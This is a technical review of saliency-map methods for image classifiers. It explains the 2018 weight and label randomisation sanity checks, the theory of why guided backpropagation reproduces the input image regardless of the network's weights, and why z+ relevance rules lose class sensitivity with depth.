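They also used the file size of each compressed map as a secondary measure, reasoning that a good map should be sparse and orderly. For ImageNet, the average PNG file was 177 kilobytes for the gradient map, 164 for the deconvnet and 154 for LRP. File size is objective, but a small file reflects much the same tidiness that appeals to a viewer, and a blank image would have a smaller file than any of these maps.

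### Why the warnings changed little

One reason appears in the Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues treated the sharp maps' weak class sensitivity as a problem that adding a second method could fix, and they built Guided Grad-CAM to do so. The combined map does respond to the class, as the viewers' answers confirmed, but its fine detail still comes from a map that is nearly the same for every class.

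The Grad-CAM paper described the stripes in its Guided Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" as important for predicting that kind of cat. But the guided backpropagation map for "boxer", the dog in the same photograph, was indistinguishable from the one for the cat, so it showed the stripes too. Grad-CAM had only selected the region that contained them. The network may well have used the stripes to identify the cat, but the map is poor evidence that it did.

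Combining Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation kept guided backpropagation in use among people who knew its weakness. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that Grad-CAM lacks fine detail and in practice has to be combined with a sharper method. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also multiplied their new maps by guided backpropagation.

The best-documented reason for the preference is that the alternative, plain gradient maps, looked noisy, which many papers complain about. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) described guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps as easier for people to interpret than gradient maps but less class-sensitive. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) calls the plain gradient very noisy before explaining its choice of a variant of guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues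 wrote that they multiplied Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation rather than by the deconvnet because the deconvnet maps had artefacts and were generally noisier. Both combinations had scored 61.23 per cent in their study with viewers, so accuracy gave them no reason to prefer either.

The photographs probably also helped sustain the preference for guided backpropagation. A map that ignores the class can still look right when a photograph contains only one object, because there is nothing else to highlight. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that most ImageNet images have only one class, so their localisation score did not fully capture class sensitivity. When they used the guided ReLU rule inside Grad-CAM, the maps became less class-sensitive, yet the localisation error fell slightly, from 59.65 to 59.14 per cent. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's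 segmentation test, a blurred spot in a fixed position had scored within two points of the deconvnet. The effect of these photographic habits on researchers' preference is an inference, but the measurements support it strongly.

There is much less evidence that researchers misled one another by printing only their best pictures. Smilkov and colleagues printed three photographs on which guided backpropagation did badly beside three on which it did well, and published maps for more than 200 images online. Selvaraju and colleagues included randomly sampled photographs in their appendix. Selection may have mattered in other papers, since a paper has room for only a few examples and authors illustrating a method naturally pick clear ones. Establishing that it did would require comparing the published maps with the discarded ones.

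Convenience can help explain why saliency maps spread, but it is a weak explanation for why researchers preferred the sharp ones. Grün and colleagues released a library for visualising networks in 2016, and Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and VisualBackProp all came with published code. Guided backpropagation was easy to add to an existing program, since it changes one rule at the ReLU. But the gradient map was easier still, because, as Mahendran and Vedaldi pointed out, any toolbox for training these networks already contains the code for an ordinary backward pass.

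It is conjecture that demand from other sciences helped keep the sharp maps popular in these years. A biologist or doctor who wanted to know what a network responded to might reasonably choose the picture with recognisable structures, and would be less likely to have read a computer vision paper about unit selectivity. The 2025 electrocardiogram study shows that guided backpropagation did reach medical research, but not that such users kept it popular between 2015 and 2017. The documented choices from those years came from computer vision researchers who had seen the class problem for themselves.

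## The 2018 tests that compared trained and randomised networks

By 2017, researchers knew that guided backpropagation maps hardly change when a different class or unit is chosen. Adebayo and colleagues made a much larger change by keeping the photograph and class the same and destroying what the network had learned. Most of the team worked at Google Brain, and one member, Been Kim, was also testing a method she had helped develop, SmoothGrad.

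### What a failed test rules out

Every saliency method ignores some changes. An edge detector, for example, draws the same picture of a bird regardless of the network under study. Adebayo and colleagues used this observation to rule out methods. If destroying something a task depends on leaves the map unchanged, the method cannot serve that task.

An engineer may want to know whether a car classifier relies on the road surface, which depends on the network's weights. If the trained network and a network with random weights give the same map, nobody can tell from the map which network produced it, or use it to find a fault that only one of them has. This reasoning does not require a known correct map, because the two maps are compared only with each other.

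The argument is conclusive only if the two maps are identical. If they are only similar, the difference between them could still carry information about the network, though a viewer who cannot see that difference cannot use it.

Passing the randomisation test does not show that a saliency method explains the network. A program that printed static, using the network's weights as the seed for its random numbers, would pass because it would give a completely different picture for every network, but it would explain none of them. One of the reviews that NIPS published with the paper in 2018 also noted that the tests can identify bad explanations but not really good ones. Adebayo and colleagues described the work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

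A map that fails because it ignores the weights is useless for debugging, but it may still reflect the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues allowed that it could be used for tasks where knowledge of the architecture is enough.

Kim (2021), in *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, answered the possible objection that a map is worth having even if it does not follow the prediction, because it might show features the network could have used. In Kim's example, maps highlight a dotty texture in scans of four organs. A viewer who believes that the network detects cancer by its dots would conclude that all four organs have cancer. If only two do, the maps have misled the viewer about the other two.

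### Randomising the weights

The main experiment used an Inception v3 network already trained on ImageNet. Its top five predictions included the correct class 93.9 per cent of the time. Adebayo and colleagues divided the network into 17 blocks and replaced the learned values with random numbers one block at a time. In this procedure, called cascading randomisation, they started at the layer that produces the logits and worked down to the first convolutional layer, leaving each block random as they moved to the next. After each step they made a new saliency map for the same photograph, such as one of a small bird called a junco, and compared it with the trained network's map.

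The first step makes the network useless as a classifier. The lower layers still detect everything they learned to detect, but the logit for "junco" is now a random mixture of their outputs, so a map for "junco" explains a meaningless number. The later steps also destroy the learned features, and after the seventeenth step only the architecture remains.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed, so Adebayo and colleagues counted these methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The researchers reported that the maps from these methods did not change on any network or dataset, however much randomisation degraded the network. The other networks were a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). Before randomisation, their accuracy on the digits was 99.2 and 98.7 per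 cent respectively.

The claim that guided backpropagation maps did not change was too strong, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged in a correction published with their code. The maps do not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but they become distorted when the lower layers are randomised. Even with every layer randomised, the map looked very much like the input photograph. The correction weakens the result less than it might seem to, because the lower layers respond to simple patterns that many classes share, while the higher layers combine these patterns to distinguish a junco from other birds. A map that does not depend on the higher layers therefore omits most of the explanation for why the network chose "junco".

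Cascading randomisation is limited because by the time it reaches the lower layers, every layer above them is already random. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomised each layer alone, leaving the others trained. They reported that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same whichever layer they randomised.

The researchers found the same problem on a medical task. They trained a related network, Inception v4, to estimate children's ages in months from bone X-rays, then made one guided backpropagation map with the trained weights and another with random weights. They described the two maps as virtually indistinguishable. The comparison shows only one X-ray, but it illustrates a practical danger, since a radiologist who saw the bones neatly outlined could not tell from the map that the network had learned nothing.

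The finding that Guided Grad-CAM did not change deserves less confidence than the one about guided backpropagation. A Guided Grad-CAM map is the product of a Grad-CAM map and a guided backpropagation map. Grad-CAM maps change when the top layers are randomised, so the product should change too, at least wherever the Grad-CAM map goes from bright to dark. One of the NIPS reviewers noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted draft looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them. In one case, a corner where Grad-CAM gave zero was still visible in the Guided Grad-CAM map, which could not happen if the two maps had been multiplied. The published paper gives the correct formula but still reports that Guided Grad-CAM did not change.

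A few months earlier, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had drawn broader conclusions in a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They wrote in summary that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained networks, without exempting any method. They had used 200 test images from each collection and a single measure of similarity. Even in these tests, the gradient map changed more than any other map, which surprised them.

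*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) conjectured that saliency maps mostly reflect a network's low layers, and that the architecture largely determines what those layers pick up, even before training. It cited earlier research in which a simple classifier trained on the outputs of a small random network misread only 2 per cent of the MNIST digits. Random filters evidently preserve much of the picture, so a map that resembles the picture is not evidence that the network has been trained. All of these results come from a few standard datasets, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of the weight-randomisation test depends on the images and the task.

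### Measuring how alike two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues did not want to replace one visual impression with another, so they also compared the maps numerically. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation. It orders the n pixels of each map from lowest score to highest and compares the two orders. If d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks, and no scores are tied, the correlation is

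ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Adebayo and colleagues computed a signed and an unsigned version. The signed version uses the scores as they are, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks at the bottom. The unsigned version takes absolute values first, so the same pixel ranks near the top.

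For ImageNet they added two measures designed for natural images, and computed both without taking absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows, here five pixels wide. The other measure, based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions in which brightness changes within each cell, and correlates the records from the two maps. The "gradients" in its name are changes in brightness across a picture, not the derivatives of a network.

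"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with random noise, averaging over 50 ImageNet photographs, and compared pairs of noise pictures, to find out how its similarity measures score unrelated pictures.

| Pair compared | Signed rank correlation | Unsigned rank correlation | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map and noise | −0.00049 | 0.00032 | −0.0016 | 0.00027 |
| Integrated gradients and noise | 0.00084 | 0.00059 | 0.0048 | 0.00018 |
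| Gradient times input and noise | 0.00081 | 0.00099 | −0.0024 | 0.00023 |
| Two pictures of uniform noise | 0.00016 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.00076 |
| Two pictures of Gaussian noise | 0.00018 | 0.00043 | −0.0013 | 0.00023 |

Nearly all of these values are practically zero, so a clearly positive value for two saliency maps means that they have something in common. The table does not show how much similarity is too much. Faithful maps of two different networks might also resemble each other, because both networks might use the bird's head, and nobody knows how strongly such maps should correlate. The paper sets no cut-off between passing and failing.

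The measures also gave conflicting results for Grad-CAM. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the original as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and these were the three highest-scoring methods. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless judged that Grad-CAM was sensitive to the weights. SSIM may be a poor measure for smooth, coarse heat maps, since two such maps can match over large dark areas while their bright spots differ. Still, whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on which measure one trusts.

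### Why the bird remained visible

After several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, a viewer could still make out the junco in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps. Unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG also showed a resemblance to the trained network's maps, but signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Both methods multiply derivatives by the pixel values, or by their distance from a baseline, which keeps the bird visible in the map. Suppose a photograph has two dark pixels with values 1 and 2 and two bright pixels with values 8 and 9. In the trained network the derivatives are 1, −1, 1 and −1. After randomisation they are −1, −1, 1 and 1.

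| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 1 | −2 | 8 | −9 |
| Gradient times input, randomised | −1 | −2 | 8 | 9 |
| Either map in absolute values | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

Shown in absolute values, the two maps both look identical to the photograph, and their rank correlation is 1. With the signs kept, the four pixels rank 3, 2, 4 and 1 in the trained map and 2, 1, 3 and 4 in the randomised one. The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/60, or −0.2. The fourth pixel changed from the strongest evidence against the class to the strongest evidence for it, which is not visible in the unsigned maps.

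Real derivatives vary in size as well as in sign, so the match in a real map is not perfect. Adebayo and colleagues tested the effect on ImageNet photographs by multiplying them by two different sets of random numbers and comparing the products. The photograph still dominated the products, even when the random numbers changed drastically. A NIPS reviewer had suspected that the effect came mainly from MNIST, where most of each picture is black and any product with a black pixel is zero. The ImageNet experiment makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the effect is strongest for pictures that are mostly black.

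Adebayo and colleagues also printed maps that kept the signs of the scores, with one colour for positive and another for negative. Keeping the signs helps less than one might expect. A viewer can see that the colours have changed, but the outline by which people recognise a bird is still there. Smilkov and colleagues had preferred unsigned maps for ImageNet photographs because they were clearer, but those maps do not show even the change in colour.

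A linear model shows the same thing algebraically. Let the output be w·x, where w is the list of weights. The gradient map is w, so random weights give a map of pure noise. For integrated gradients, the derivative is w everywhere on the path from the baseline x̄ to the picture x, so its average is also w:

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ w dα = (x − x̄) × w.

With a black baseline this is the photograph multiplied pixel by pixel by the weights, which for random weights is a noisy version of the photograph. (The paper prints w/2 in place of w, which is a slip. In the two-pixel network 3x₁ − 2x₂, the grey picture (5, 5) has scores of 15 and −10, which add up to the output of 5, as the method requires. Half of each would add up to 2.5.)

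Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to the workshop paper in *A Note about* (2018). They randomised a digit classifier from the top down and printed the sum of the raw scores under each integrated gradients map. The sum matters for judging the method fairly because it approximates the difference between the logit for the digit and the logit for a black image, which the picture does not show. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1, which discards the sum. They argued that a viewer usually cannot see such a property anyway.

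On Inception v3, the gradient map, gradient times input and integrated gradients had the same signed correlations. By that measure, the two product methods are as sensitive to the weights as the gradient map, which passed. Someone who uses the scores in a calculation can benefit from that sensitivity, but most people who use saliency maps look at the picture, and they will probably miss it.

### Training on shuffled labels

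Random weights are an extreme case, because nobody would deploy an untrained network. For the second test, the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so that one handwritten 0 might be labelled 7 and the next 3. A large network can memorise these labels, but it learns nothing true about the pictures from them. They trained each network until it gave more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels correctly, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing.

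Adebayo and colleagues then made maps for the same test pictures with the network trained on random labels and with one trained on the true labels. If the two maps match, the method cannot explain anything that depends on the relation between pictures and labels. They gave the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its maps look the same as those from a network trained on the real diagnoses, the method does not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

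Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps also changed and became more disconnected. The integrated gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in their signs, and the shape of the input was still obvious. The guided backpropagation map visibly changed this time, but for a handwritten 0 it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The researchers thought an analyst relying on visual inspection alone could conceivably accept the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps from the badly trained network as legitimate.

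This evidence is weaker than the evidence from random weights. One NIPS reviewer pointed out that the features that help a network classify a picture might also help it memorise the picture. A network that memorises one particular 0 as a "7" still has to use the strokes, since the rest of the picture is black. A faithful map could then highlight much the same pixels for both networks. The reviewer agreed that one would still hope to see a difference, and after the rebuttal still asked for a fuller discussion of this test and more results on ImageNet.

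A map that covers the digit in both the trained and the randomised network is not necessarily wrong, but it is no reason to believe that the network has learned to read digits, even though a viewer would naturally take it as one.

### The edge detector

If a map hardly depends on the network, its detail must come from the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues illustrated this by placing the maps for three photographs beside the output of an edge detector. Guided backpropagation and its variants, which had barely responded to randomisation, produced the maps that most resembled the edge detector's output, both by eye and by SSIM.

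The researchers also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and made the maps again. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked like the old ones. These methods evidently need little more than the edges to produce their usual maps.

Adebayo and colleagues warned that people who read highlighted edges as an explanation risk confirmation bias. Someone who sees a photograph of a junco and the label "junco" already expects the bird to have mattered, so when the map outlines its beak and wing, they take this as confirmation. But an edge detector would outline the same beak and wing even if the network had answered "lighthouse". It would also outline whatever else is in the photograph, but a viewer looking for the bird can easily disregard those lines.

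A saliency map can look like the output of an edge detector and still be faithful to the network, and the NIPS reviewers objected to any suggestion otherwise. One called the likeness unsurprising, since neural networks do process edges and shapes. Another thought the maps only somewhat similar to the edge detector's output and said the differences might reflect the model. These objections are fair, because a faithful map of a network that recognised juncos entirely by their outlines would look like an outline. The likeness counts against guided backpropagation because, in the other experiment, its maps still showed the outlines after randomisation had erased everything the network had learned.

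### How an untrained layer can draw edges

Adebayo and colleagues also tried to explain why a network that hasn't learned to detect edges would still produce them in its saliency maps. They analysed a network with one 3×3 convolutional filter, followed by a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. A single row of pixels shows the same mechanism with less arithmetic.

Let the row have twelve pixels, six with the value 0 and then six with the value 1, so that there is one edge, between pixels 6 and 7. At each pixel i that has a neighbour on both sides, the filter subtracts the right neighbour from the left one:

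r(i) = x(i−1) − x(i+1).

The network applies a ReLU to each response and adds up the results. In the flat parts of the row, the two neighbours are equal, so the response is 0. At pixels 6 and 7, the left neighbour is 0 and the right neighbour is 1, so the response is −1 and the ReLU sets it to 0.

To find the gradient at pixel i, note that its value enters two responses. It is the left neighbour in r(i+1), where it has a plus sign, and the right neighbour in r(i−1), where it has a minus sign. Write a(i) = 1 if the unit at position i is active and 0 if it is not. Then

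∂f/∂x(i) = a(i+1) − a(i−1).

Adebayo and colleagues count a unit with an input of exactly 0 as active, and the table follows them.

| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter response | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

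At pixel 5, for instance, the gradient is a(6) − a(4) = 0 − 1 = −1, and at pixel 7 it is a(8) − a(6) = 1 − 0 = 1. In the flat interior, both neighbouring units are active and the two terms cancel. (The two pixels at each end of the row enter only one response each, so nothing cancels there, but this is caused by the border rather than the picture.) In absolute values, the map is a bright band four pixels wide, centred on the edge, with dark areas on either side, even though the filter was not trained to find edges in order to classify anything.

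More generally, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. Inside a uniform area, every neighbourhood has the same pattern of active units, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern can differ, and so can the gradient.

An edge does not always appear in the map, though. If the row runs from bright to dark, the responses at the edge are 1 instead of −1, every unit counts as active, and the interior of the map is blank. Most software treats an input of exactly 0 as inactive, and under that convention only the bright-to-dark edge appears. Either way, this one filter marks edges in only one direction. A real layer has dozens of filters with different weights, so most edges will probably affect some of them. One of the NIPS reviewers called the analysis hand-wavy and was not convinced that edges had to appear,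 and Adebayo and colleagues suggested only that a similar principle might hold for networks with many layers. Another reviewer observed that a single convolutional layer with pooling is more or less an edge detector, so a map that shows edges may represent it correctly.

The example also cannot explain why guided backpropagation failed where the gradient map passed. In this network, the final sum sends a gradient of 1 back to every unit, so the guided rule has no negative gradients to discard. Apart from the treatment of zeros, the two methods therefore give the same map. Other differences appear only in deeper networks, where the guided rule removes negative gradients at layer after layer. A theorem published the same year shows that, under certain assumptions, the guided rule partly recovers the input in such networks.

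## Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel studied a network slightly larger than the one-filter example. About half of the gradients arriving at this network's ReLUs are negative. They concluded that guided backpropagation in this network approximately reproduces the input, whatever class the user asks about.

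### A three-layer network with random weights

The network consists of a convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that produces the logits. Each of its N filters slides over the image and responds to every small patch. Let wᵢ be a filter, yⱼ a patch, and vᵢⱼ the upper weight, which connects the response of filter i at patch j to the chosen logit. The logit is

f(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼ · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ).

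The network has had no training. Every weight is an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

On the backward pass, the gradient arriving at each ReLU is the upper weight vᵢⱼ. If the ReLU passes this gradient, it is multiplied by the filter wᵢ and added to the map at the pixels of patch j. The saliency map at each patch is therefore a weighted sum of filters, and the methods differ only in which filters they include.

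A two-pixel patch with values 3 and 4 illustrates the consequences. Suppose each of four filters is used by two units, one with an upper weight of +1 and the other with −1. The table lists what each pair of units adds to the map.

| Filter | Response to (3, 4) | Gradient map | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | 25 | (0, 0) | (7, 1) | (7, 1) |
| (−1, 7) | 25 | (0, 0) | (−1, 7) | (−1, 7) |
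| (−7, −1) | −25 | (0, 0) | (−7, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −7) | −25 | (0, 0) | (1, −7) | (0, 0) |
| **Sum** | | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 8) |

The gradient map includes each active filter twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two copies cancel. The deconvnet drops the negative upper weights but includes filters whether or not they were active, so opposite filters cancel. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters that responded to the patch and adds them with the same sign, which gives exactly twice the patch.

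If the patch is (−4, 3) instead, the active filters are (−1, 7) and (−7, −1), and the guided sum is (−8, 6), again twice the patch. Pixel values can be negative because many networks subtract the average brightness first. The weights are the same in both cases, so the pattern in the map cannot come from them.

I chose these filters to cancel perfectly, but random filters do much the same on average.

 

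Each random filter has one part that points along the patch and another that points sideways. The sideways part is as likely to point one way as the other, so over many filters it averages to zero. The part along the patch would also average to zero, but the ReLU removes every filter for which it is negative. What remains has an average of

E[w, counted as 0 if w · y ≤ 0] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The average filter is thus about 0.4c long and points in the direction of the patch. For (3, 4), whose length is 5, it is (0.24c, 0.32c). (The paper's proof sketch prints twice this figure, which is the average over the active filters alone. The difference disappears when the map is rescaled for display.)

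This average remains in the map only if the upper weights don't average to zero. Guided backpropagation sets the negative upper weights to zero, which raises their average to 0.4c, so each patch contributes about 0.16c² in its own direction. The gradient map keeps the negative weights, so the upper weights average to zero and the expected map is zero. With a finite number of filters, a small random remainder is left, which rescaling makes visible as static.

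### From patches to a picture

Neighbouring patches overlap, so each pixel receives contributions from several of them. Adding up the patches at their original brightness would give the image itself, with each pixel multiplied by the number of patches that cover it. But guided backpropagation returns only the direction of each patch, y/‖y‖, which is the same for a faint pattern and a strong one. Nie and colleagues conclude that the map approximates x by assuming that all patches have the same length and ignoring the borders of the image.

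Real patches differ greatly in length, and the assumption changes what the map looks like. One example is a row of twelve pixels, six with the value 1 and six with the value 10, and a filter three pixels wide. Adding up the patch directions without the assumption gives the following values around the edge.

| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
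| Sum of patch directions | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.27 | 1.86 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The two flat areas differ tenfold in brightness in the image but are equal in the map, where only the edge between them stands out. Subtracting the average brightness first would give the two areas opposite signs, so the map would still distinguish them, but it would not preserve how bright each one was. The derivation therefore supports the recovery of outlines and local patterns better than the recovery of the whole image.

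Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in the proof of this theorem. The corrected proof still relies on patches of equal length.

### Why small filters matter

The sideways parts never cancel completely. If a patch contains p numbers, the average of the sideways parts over N filters has a typical length of about c√(p/2N), while the part along the patch stays at 0.4c however large the patch is. For a filter of 3×3 pixels and three colours, p is 27, so with 256 filters the sideways remainder is about 0.23c, which is already smaller than the part along the patch.

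In a fully connected network, each unit's "patch" is the whole photograph. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, p is 150,528. With 4,096 units, the remainder is about 4.3c, more than ten times as large as the part that resembles the photograph.

Nie and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a general bound on how fast such averages converge. The number of filters needed grows with p/ε², where p is the number of weights in each filter and ε is the permitted error. They estimated that an error below 0.1 would require at most thousands of 3×3×3 filters.

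They then tested the prediction with a photograph of a tabby cat. The convolutional network had 256 random 7×7×3 filters with a stride of two pixels, and the fully connected network had 4,096 hidden units. Applying three methods to each network produced six maps. Only the guided backpropagation map from the convolutional network showed the cat, and the other five looked like noise.

Adding filters or hidden units made the guided map clearer in both networks. But even with 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than the convolutional network did with 64 filters. This probably exaggerates the difference, because limits on computing power forced the researchers to shrink the fully connected network's input to 64 by 64 pixels. By the formula above, the remainder is about 0.3c for that network and 1.1c for a single patch in the convolutional one. But each pixel in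 the convolutional network lies in 9 to 16 overlapping patches, and averaging over a dozen of them reduces 1.1c to about 0.3c. With the remainders about equal, the larger picture is easier for a human viewer to recognise, since a cat remains visible in it through a good deal of noise.

### Pooling and depth

Max-pooling explains why the deconvnet also often produces recognisable pictures, even though it gives noise in the three-layer network. A max-pooling switch records the position of the largest response in a block. That response is usually positive, which means the filter was active on the patch, so the deconvnet adds up roughly the same filters as guided backpropagation. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the cat appeared in the deconvnet map, while the gradient map remained noise. Switches sometimes select an inactive filter or miss an active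 one, and the researchers suggested that these errors cause the odd texture in deconvnet maps.

The analysis extends to deep networks because the signal reaching the first layer still behaves approximately like a set of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. The signal is a sum of very many random terms, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution. It can therefore replace the upper weights in the three-layer calculation. This step is an approximation, since it requires wide layers and treats several weakly related quantities as independent. The experiment agreed with it, as guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced fine details of the photograph in VGG-16 with random weights.

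A random ResNet-50, a deeper network in which some connections skip layers, produced similar maps but with a grid-like texture. Nie and colleagues conjectured that the skip connections caused the texture.

### What training changes

Random filters point in every direction, so about half of them respond positively to any patch. Trained filters are more selective. Many filters in the first layer of a trained network detect edges and output zero on a uniform patch. If no filter responds to a patch, no signal passes back through it. Nie and colleagues call these gaps "dead zones". The patches that remain are mostly those with edges, so a trained network produces something closer to a line drawing than to the full picture a random network produces.

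Combining trained and random layers in VGG-16 showed where this effect arises. As trained weights were loaded from the bottom up, the map lost more of the image with each additional group of convolutional layers. Once the trained weights reached the last group, the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network, whether the dense layers above, which combine the features into a choice between classes, were trained or random.

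The researchers also randomised one layer at a time and kept the others trained. Randomising the first convolutional layer blurred the map. Randomising a middle layer left the map clean but with much of the background still visible, and randomising one near the top of the convolutional layers had little visible effect. These results agree with the correction that Adebayo and colleagues published.

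Nie and colleagues compared a trained network's guided backpropagation map with the output of an edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour. Guided backpropagation removed some background patches that the edge detector highlighted, so the map is not just an edge map. It shows which patches the trained convolutional filters let through, but very little about how the network used those patches to choose a class.

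The argument for that last claim is weaker than the one for random networks. Nie and colleagues compared the weights leading into pairs of units in the first dense layer of the trained VGG-16 and found that their histograms were almost the same. They inferred that every unit in that layer sends back nearly the same picture, so any positive mixture of these pictures also looks the same. But different weight vectors can have identical histograms, as (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) do. The inference holds if the weights behave like independent random draws, because the earlier averaging argument then applies. The histograms are consistent with this condition but don't establish it.

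*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, treats guided backpropagation's insensitivity to a network's weights as an empirical finding, not a theorem. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) disputes the interpretation of this finding and argues that maps aligned with the input capture information that matters to the network's decision.

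### Changing the class

If guided backpropagation redraws the image, its map should stay the same when the user asks about another class. Nie and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they made maps for two randomly chosen class logits and measured the Euclidean distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for gradient maps than for guided backpropagation or deconvnet maps, both in VGG-16 with random weights and in the trained network. In the trained network, the distance was slightly larger for deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

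A large distance between the maps for two classes does not show that a method explains the class, and neither does passing a randomisation test. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) found that Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method that passes back only positive contributions, had a larger average distance between classes than guided backpropagation. Yet its two maps were sometimes practically identical, and at other times one was entirely blank because the logit was negative, which raised the average without explaining anything.

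Nie and colleagues also changed the network's classification while barely changing the photograph. They used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, to make VGG-16 classify a panda as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps remained almost the same. Maps that explained the classification should have changed with it, whereas maps that redrew the panda should have stayed the same because the panda had hardly changed.

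This experiment used one photograph. The gradient map might have changed anyway, given the fluctuations Smilkov and colleagues had found, so the nearly constant guided map is the more informative result.

### How later layers lose their influence

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that maps from several other methods are also independent of a network's later layers, but for a different mathematical reason. Many of these methods use the z⁺ rule, which passes the logit down through the layers as a quantity called relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions, where a contribution is a weight multiplied by an activity. A unit with a relevance of 8 that receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2 passes down 6, 2 and 0.

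The shares for one layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the complete backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Suppose that a network has two units in each layer and that its three matrices, from the pixels upwards, are as follows, with a semicolon between rows:

A₁ = [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6], A₂ = [0.7 0.3; 0.3 0.7], A₃ = [0.6 0.3; 0.4 0.7].

In the full product A₁A₂A₃, the first column is the map for "dog" and the second is the map for "cat". The cosine similarity in the table is 1 when two columns point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

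| Product | First column | Second column | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.74 |
| A₁A₂ | (0.680, 0.320) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.95 |
| A₁A₂A₃ | (0.616, 0.384) | (0.568, 0.432) | 0.996 |

Each new column is a mixture of the two columns in the row above. For example, (0.68, 0.32) is 0.7 times (0.8, 0.2) plus 0.3 times (0.4, 0.6). Because the matrices have no negative entries, a mixture always lies between the columns it combines, and the range of possible maps narrows with every layer. After three layers, the maps for "dog" and "cat" are almost the same. A different A₃ could not have moved them outside the range set by the two layers below.

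If the columns end up pointing in exactly the same direction, the matrix has rank one. It can then be written as C = cγᵀ, and multiplying it by any starting vector v gives

Cv = (γᵀv)c.

The starting vector carries all the information about the class and the later layers, but it affects only the number γᵀv. That number can scale the map or reverse its sign, but it doesn't change the pattern c.

Negative entries can prevent this collapse. For example, the columns of [1 −1; 1 1] remain perpendicular in every power of the matrix. True gradients use the signed weights, so the gradient map does not converge in this way.

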